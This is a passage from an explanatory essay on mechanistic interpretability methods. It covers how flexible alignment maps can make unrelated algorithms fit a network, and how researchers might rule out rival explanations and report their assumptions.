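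The problem grew with the size of the network. As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches under swaps rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one such match. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the numbers, but adding operations beyond four did not reduce them significantly further. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked. Nobody has done a similar count for a language model, where an exhaustive search is impossible.

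### Matching any algorithm to any network

In the XOR experiments, each variable had to match particular neurons. Distributed alignment search relaxes this requirement by letting the alignment map recombine the neurons first. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* examines what happens if the map can be any reversible function, however complicated.

In the arithmetic example, suppose the network follows products-first, and one of its late layers holds the answer, 20, and c, which is 4. If the map allows division, "the sum" can be defined as 20/4=5. In the donor run, with a=1, b=6 and c=5, the layer holds 35 and 5, so the map gives a sum of 7. For the swap, the researcher replaces the base's 5 with 7 and translates back into the layer's values, which makes the answer 7×4=28. The network then outputs 28, as sum-first predicts. This would work for every pair of inputs, although the network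 never adds a and b.

The paper proves a much more general result from five premises:

1. The possible inputs can be put in a list, even an endless one, as texts can.
2. Every layer has different activations for different inputs.
3. At every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
4. The network has enough room to give each of the algorithm's variables a place in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

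If all five premises hold, some alignment map gives the algorithm a perfect score on interchange interventions. Roughly, premise 2 lets the map recover the input from the activations and calculate any variable from that input. Premise 3 then lets the map translate a swapped value into activations that produce the predicted output.

The premises are fairly easy to satisfy. The paper proves that premise 2 almost always holds for an untrained transformer, if we ignore rounding in computer arithmetic. Premise 3 can fail in theory for models with large vocabularies, but this seems rare in practice. The more important limit is that the conclusion establishes only that a suitable map exists, not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples.

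#### Experiments on trained and untrained networks

The experiments tested whether such maps can be learned. In one task, a small network received two pairs of vectors and had to output true if both pairs matched or neither did, and false if only one did. With linear maps, the procedure that checks each pair and then compares the results scored much lower in the third layer than in earlier ones, but with non-linear maps it scored nearly perfectly in every layer. The choice of map therefore determined whether the variables seemed easier to find early in the network.

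The most complex maps also scored over 80% on an untrained version of this network. Another test used Pythia language models on sentences like the one about Mary and John. The candidate algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded the order of the names. Non-linear maps gave this algorithm 100% accuracy on untrained models, even though those models can't do the task.

A map can succeed on such a model because every scored run includes a swap, so the map determines which activations the later layers receive. Even random later layers favour "Mary" for some activations and "John" for others, and a flexible map can learn which ones to supply. The map has then learned the task, so the score provides almost no information about the model.

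One algorithm for the four vectors, which copies the first vector and then computes the answer, did not fit and scored about 50% with every type of map. Further experiments suggested that the network did hold the vector and that the non-linear map was too small. Geiger and colleagues emphasise how hard it was to learn the maps that the theorem guarantees. That is fair for this algorithm, but flexible maps succeeded on untrained networks, which is enough to make a high score with such a map unconvincing.

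#### The same argument about rocks

Geiger and colleagues connect the theorem to an older debate in philosophy. Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) argued that if any mapping from physical states to computational steps counts, almost any physical system implements any computation. For example, a rock warming in the sun passes through a series of states. Someone could label the first state "step 1" of a sorting program, the next "step 2", and so on, then claim that the rock had sorted a list.

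David Chalmers replied in 1996 that a physical system implements a computation only if each part of the computation's state corresponds to a part of the system, and those parts affect one another as the computation specifies. A sequence of labels is therefore not enough. The rock fails this requirement because changing one part of it would not have the effects that the sorting program specifies.

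Interchange interventions are one way to test Chalmers's requirement, and the theorem shows that a network can pass these tests for an algorithm that seems unrelated to it. Geiger and colleagues therefore call the theorem an even stronger triviality argument. Requiring the right causes and effects does not rule out such algorithms if the mapping between network and algorithm can be arbitrarily complicated.

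### Ways to exclude rivals

#### Restricting the map

The obvious response is to allow only linear maps. This excludes the division trick, because no linear function turns the answer and c into the sum for all inputs. The restriction also helped in the experiments on the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, where linear maps came close to a perfect score only once the model was fully trained, and their scores followed the model's own performance fairly closely.

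However, a linear map can still perform part of the computation itself, such as adding a and b, and in the Pythia experiments it sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy. It can also miss variables that a network stores non-linearly. Geiger and colleagues mention small recurrent networks that clearly store sequences this way, although they know of no such variable in a pretrained large language model. Linear maps are therefore a reasonable default for language models, but an experiment that allows only linear maps can't test whether the variable is stored linearly.

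#### Testing the map on new inputs

A map that has memorised its training examples should fail on new ones. The maps for the Pythia models passed on new sentences that used the same names, but scored poorly on sentences with names absent from training. A random split of one dataset may therefore be too easy a test.

Success on new inputs isn't sufficient either. In the task with four vectors, the map was tested on new random vectors and still scored over 80% on the untrained network. The map itself had presumably learned a general rule for comparing vectors, so its success was no evidence that the network compared them.

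#### Reporting a curve

A researcher can also vary the map's capacity and report every score. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, a non-linear map with eight layers was nearly perfect from the start of training onward, while maps with one or two layers became perfect only as training advanced. The eight-layer map's scores alone would not distinguish a model that had learned the task from one that hadn't. The smaller maps' improvement during training is evidence that the model acquired something.

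The curve doesn't show where to set the limit. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* points out that researchers debated the same question about the capacity of probes and never settled it. The curve is still more informative than a single score, particularly when compared with the curve for an untrained network.

#### Preferring the simplest explanation

Preferring simpler explanations would rule out the more contrived maps, but it helps less in choosing between reasonable procedures. Méloux and colleagues found that neither simplicity nor choosing the smallest circuit singled out one explanation in their networks. They also question whether an entirely different explanation should be rejected because it has one extra node.

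The ranking can also depend on which operations one counts. Written with AND, OR and NOT, the "at least one, not both" version of XOR has four operations, and the "only A or only B" version has five. If NOT isn't counted, each has three. The resources a network uses to compute each version may not match either count.

#### Judging by generalisation

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem's consequence. They would say that the products-first network implements sum-first under the map that divides, because the map gives a researcher real control over the output. But they deny that every such implementation is a good explanation. People usually want to know what a network will do on inputs nobody has tried, or after further training, and a contrived map is unlikely to help with that. They cite a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues, in which variables found with linear maps helped predict a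 model's behaviour on variants of a task, such as a price comparison in a different currency.

This is a reason to care about the map that doesn't depend on intuitions about what is natural. But it isn't always enough to distinguish between algorithms, because rivals such as sum-first and products-first predict the same answers on new inputs too. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to check whether the swaps still work on new inputs, or look at the network's errors.

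One could also decide that an explanation needn't be unique. Méloux and colleagues compare the situation to classical mechanics, which physicists can formulate in two ways that make identical predictions. Two explanations that work equally well may both be acceptable to someone who only wants to predict or control a network. But an algorithmic explanation is a stronger claim, because it also specifies the steps the network carries out.

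### Comparing networks without naming the procedure

Sometimes it is enough to know whether two networks follow the same procedure, whatever it is. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a test for this. They treat two procedures as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. In practice, the test compares two networks as follows:

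1. Alter parts of the first network that don't affect the behaviour, which gives a variant that should follow the same procedure.
2. Check whether the first network's activations are closer to the variant's or to the second network's. Closeness depends on how well a linear function can turn one set of activations into the other.
3. Do the same starting from the second network.
4. Repeat with new variants.

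The score is 0 if each network is always closer to its own variant, and 1 if it is closer only half the time, because the test then can't distinguish the networks.

Sun and Toneva tried this on networks whose procedures they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote four programs that sort the list and two that count duplicates, and trained 100 networks to follow each program. Networks with the same program had high scores. Networks with different sorting programs scored 0.43 with one another on average, while sorting and counting networks scored only 0.01. The method can therefore detect large and small differences between procedures, at least in networks trained this way.

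They also compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on the Mary-and-John task, for which earlier studies had reported different circuits in the two families. The average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. This is weaker evidence, because models in the same family share training data and a similar design, which could make their activations alike whatever procedure they follow. The published circuits also determined which parts of the models the test could alter.

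The scoring has a weakness too. If the first network is always closer to its own variant and the second never is, the two results cancel out and the score is 1. Reporting the two comparisons separately would be safer.

#### What the guarantees need

Sun and Toneva prove that similar activations imply similar procedures, up to a limit:

D ≤ κ₁ + κ₂ + r + 2ω + δ₁ + δ₂ + Δ

Here D is the distance between the two procedures, and r is the distance between the two networks' activations. Each κ measures how much implementations of one procedure can differ from one another. The other terms are errors. The term ω is the error in recovering the relevant parts of the circuit from the activations, δ₁ and δ₂ measure how far each network's layers are from a linear relation with its output, and Δ is the difference between the networks' outputs.

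The limit is useful only if all these terms are small. A very general procedure has many implementations, so κ is large. Even identical activations then guarantee little. Early layers usually don't contain the answer, so δ may also be large. A second result gives the converse, that very different activations imply different procedures, but it requires that small changes in a circuit cause only proportionate changes in the activations.

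The method doesn't avoid the problem of unrestricted maps. As Sun and Toneva point out, such maps make κ as large as it can be.

Their test could still help rule out rival procedures. A researcher could build one set of networks that add first and another that multiply first, then check which set the trained network resembles. If it resembled neither, that would suggest the list is missing a procedure.

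### Do papers state their assumptions?

Every method in this section depends on assumptions, such as that the variable is linear or that a patch affects only the intended route. *Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026) argues that researchers who make causal claims should state their assumptions, as economists do. It also distinguishes validation from identification. High interchange intervention accuracy validates an explanation, but it identifies the procedure only if the alignment map didn't create the match.

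They audited ten well-known papers on circuits, causal abstraction, probing and related methods. They first classified the abstracts, and found that two made an explicit causal claim without naming the basis for it and eight only implied one. They then coded the papers on three further questions:

| Question | Yes | Partly | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the paper state its identification assumptions in a dedicated section? | 0 | 6 | 4 |
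| Does it test whether the claim could be false? | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Does it keep validation scores separate from identification? | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The two papers that kept validation and identification separate were both mainly about how such methods fail.

The audit is small. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, and one person did the coding, so the counts don't estimate how common the problem is. Some of the codes also seem harsh. For example, Lin and Liu recorded no test of the claim for Wang and colleagues' study of GPT-2 small, although Wang and colleagues looked for evidence that their circuit was incomplete.

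An extension to 30 papers used two coders but gave them only the abstracts and basic details. None of the 30 was coded as having a dedicated section, but an abstract would seldom mention one. The coders also often disagreed about whether a paper disclosed its assumptions, with a kappa of 0.26, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The audit is reasonable evidence that the ten papers lacked an explicit list of assumptions, but it doesn't establish that their authors had ignored those assumptions.

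### What an author should disclose

Lin and Liu want authors to say whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, number the assumptions, test at least one of them or show how its failure would affect the result, and discuss what would change if the main assumptions failed. This would be an improvement, but a list of assumptions doesn't tell the reader which other procedures the author considered. A table of rivals would. For the claim that a network computes (a+b)×c by adding first, using the earlier swap with base 2, 3, 4 and donor 6, 1, 10, it could look like this:

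| Rival | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|
| The network multiplies first | Swapping a×c leaves the output at 20 instead of changing it to 72 |
| The alignment map does the adding | The same search scores poorly on a network built to multiply first |
| The network uses a sum stored somewhere else | Searches at other positions and layers find nothing that passes |
| The network adds first only on some inputs | Swaps succeed about equally often for every base input |

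The second row needs a network built to follow the rival procedure because an untrained network is a weaker control. A linear map could fail on an untrained network only because that network's later layers can't multiply. The map could still do the adding itself in a trained network that holds a and b separately.

The reader also needs enough detail to judge how hard the author searched for a match:

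- the type and capacity of the alignment map, with the score at each capacity tried
- how many layers, positions and settings the search covered, and how many of them passed
- the scores of the same search on an untrained network
- how the test inputs differed from those used to fit the map
- the inputs on which the explanation failed

Lan and colleagues recommend similar checks, including baselines such as random models and scrambled labels, and reporting negative cases. They also warn that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour. An author could report every item above and still have left out the right procedure.

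The author should name any other procedures that the evidence doesn't rule out. If a swap at b's position gave 28 but nobody has swapped a×c, the author should say that the network may still multiply first.
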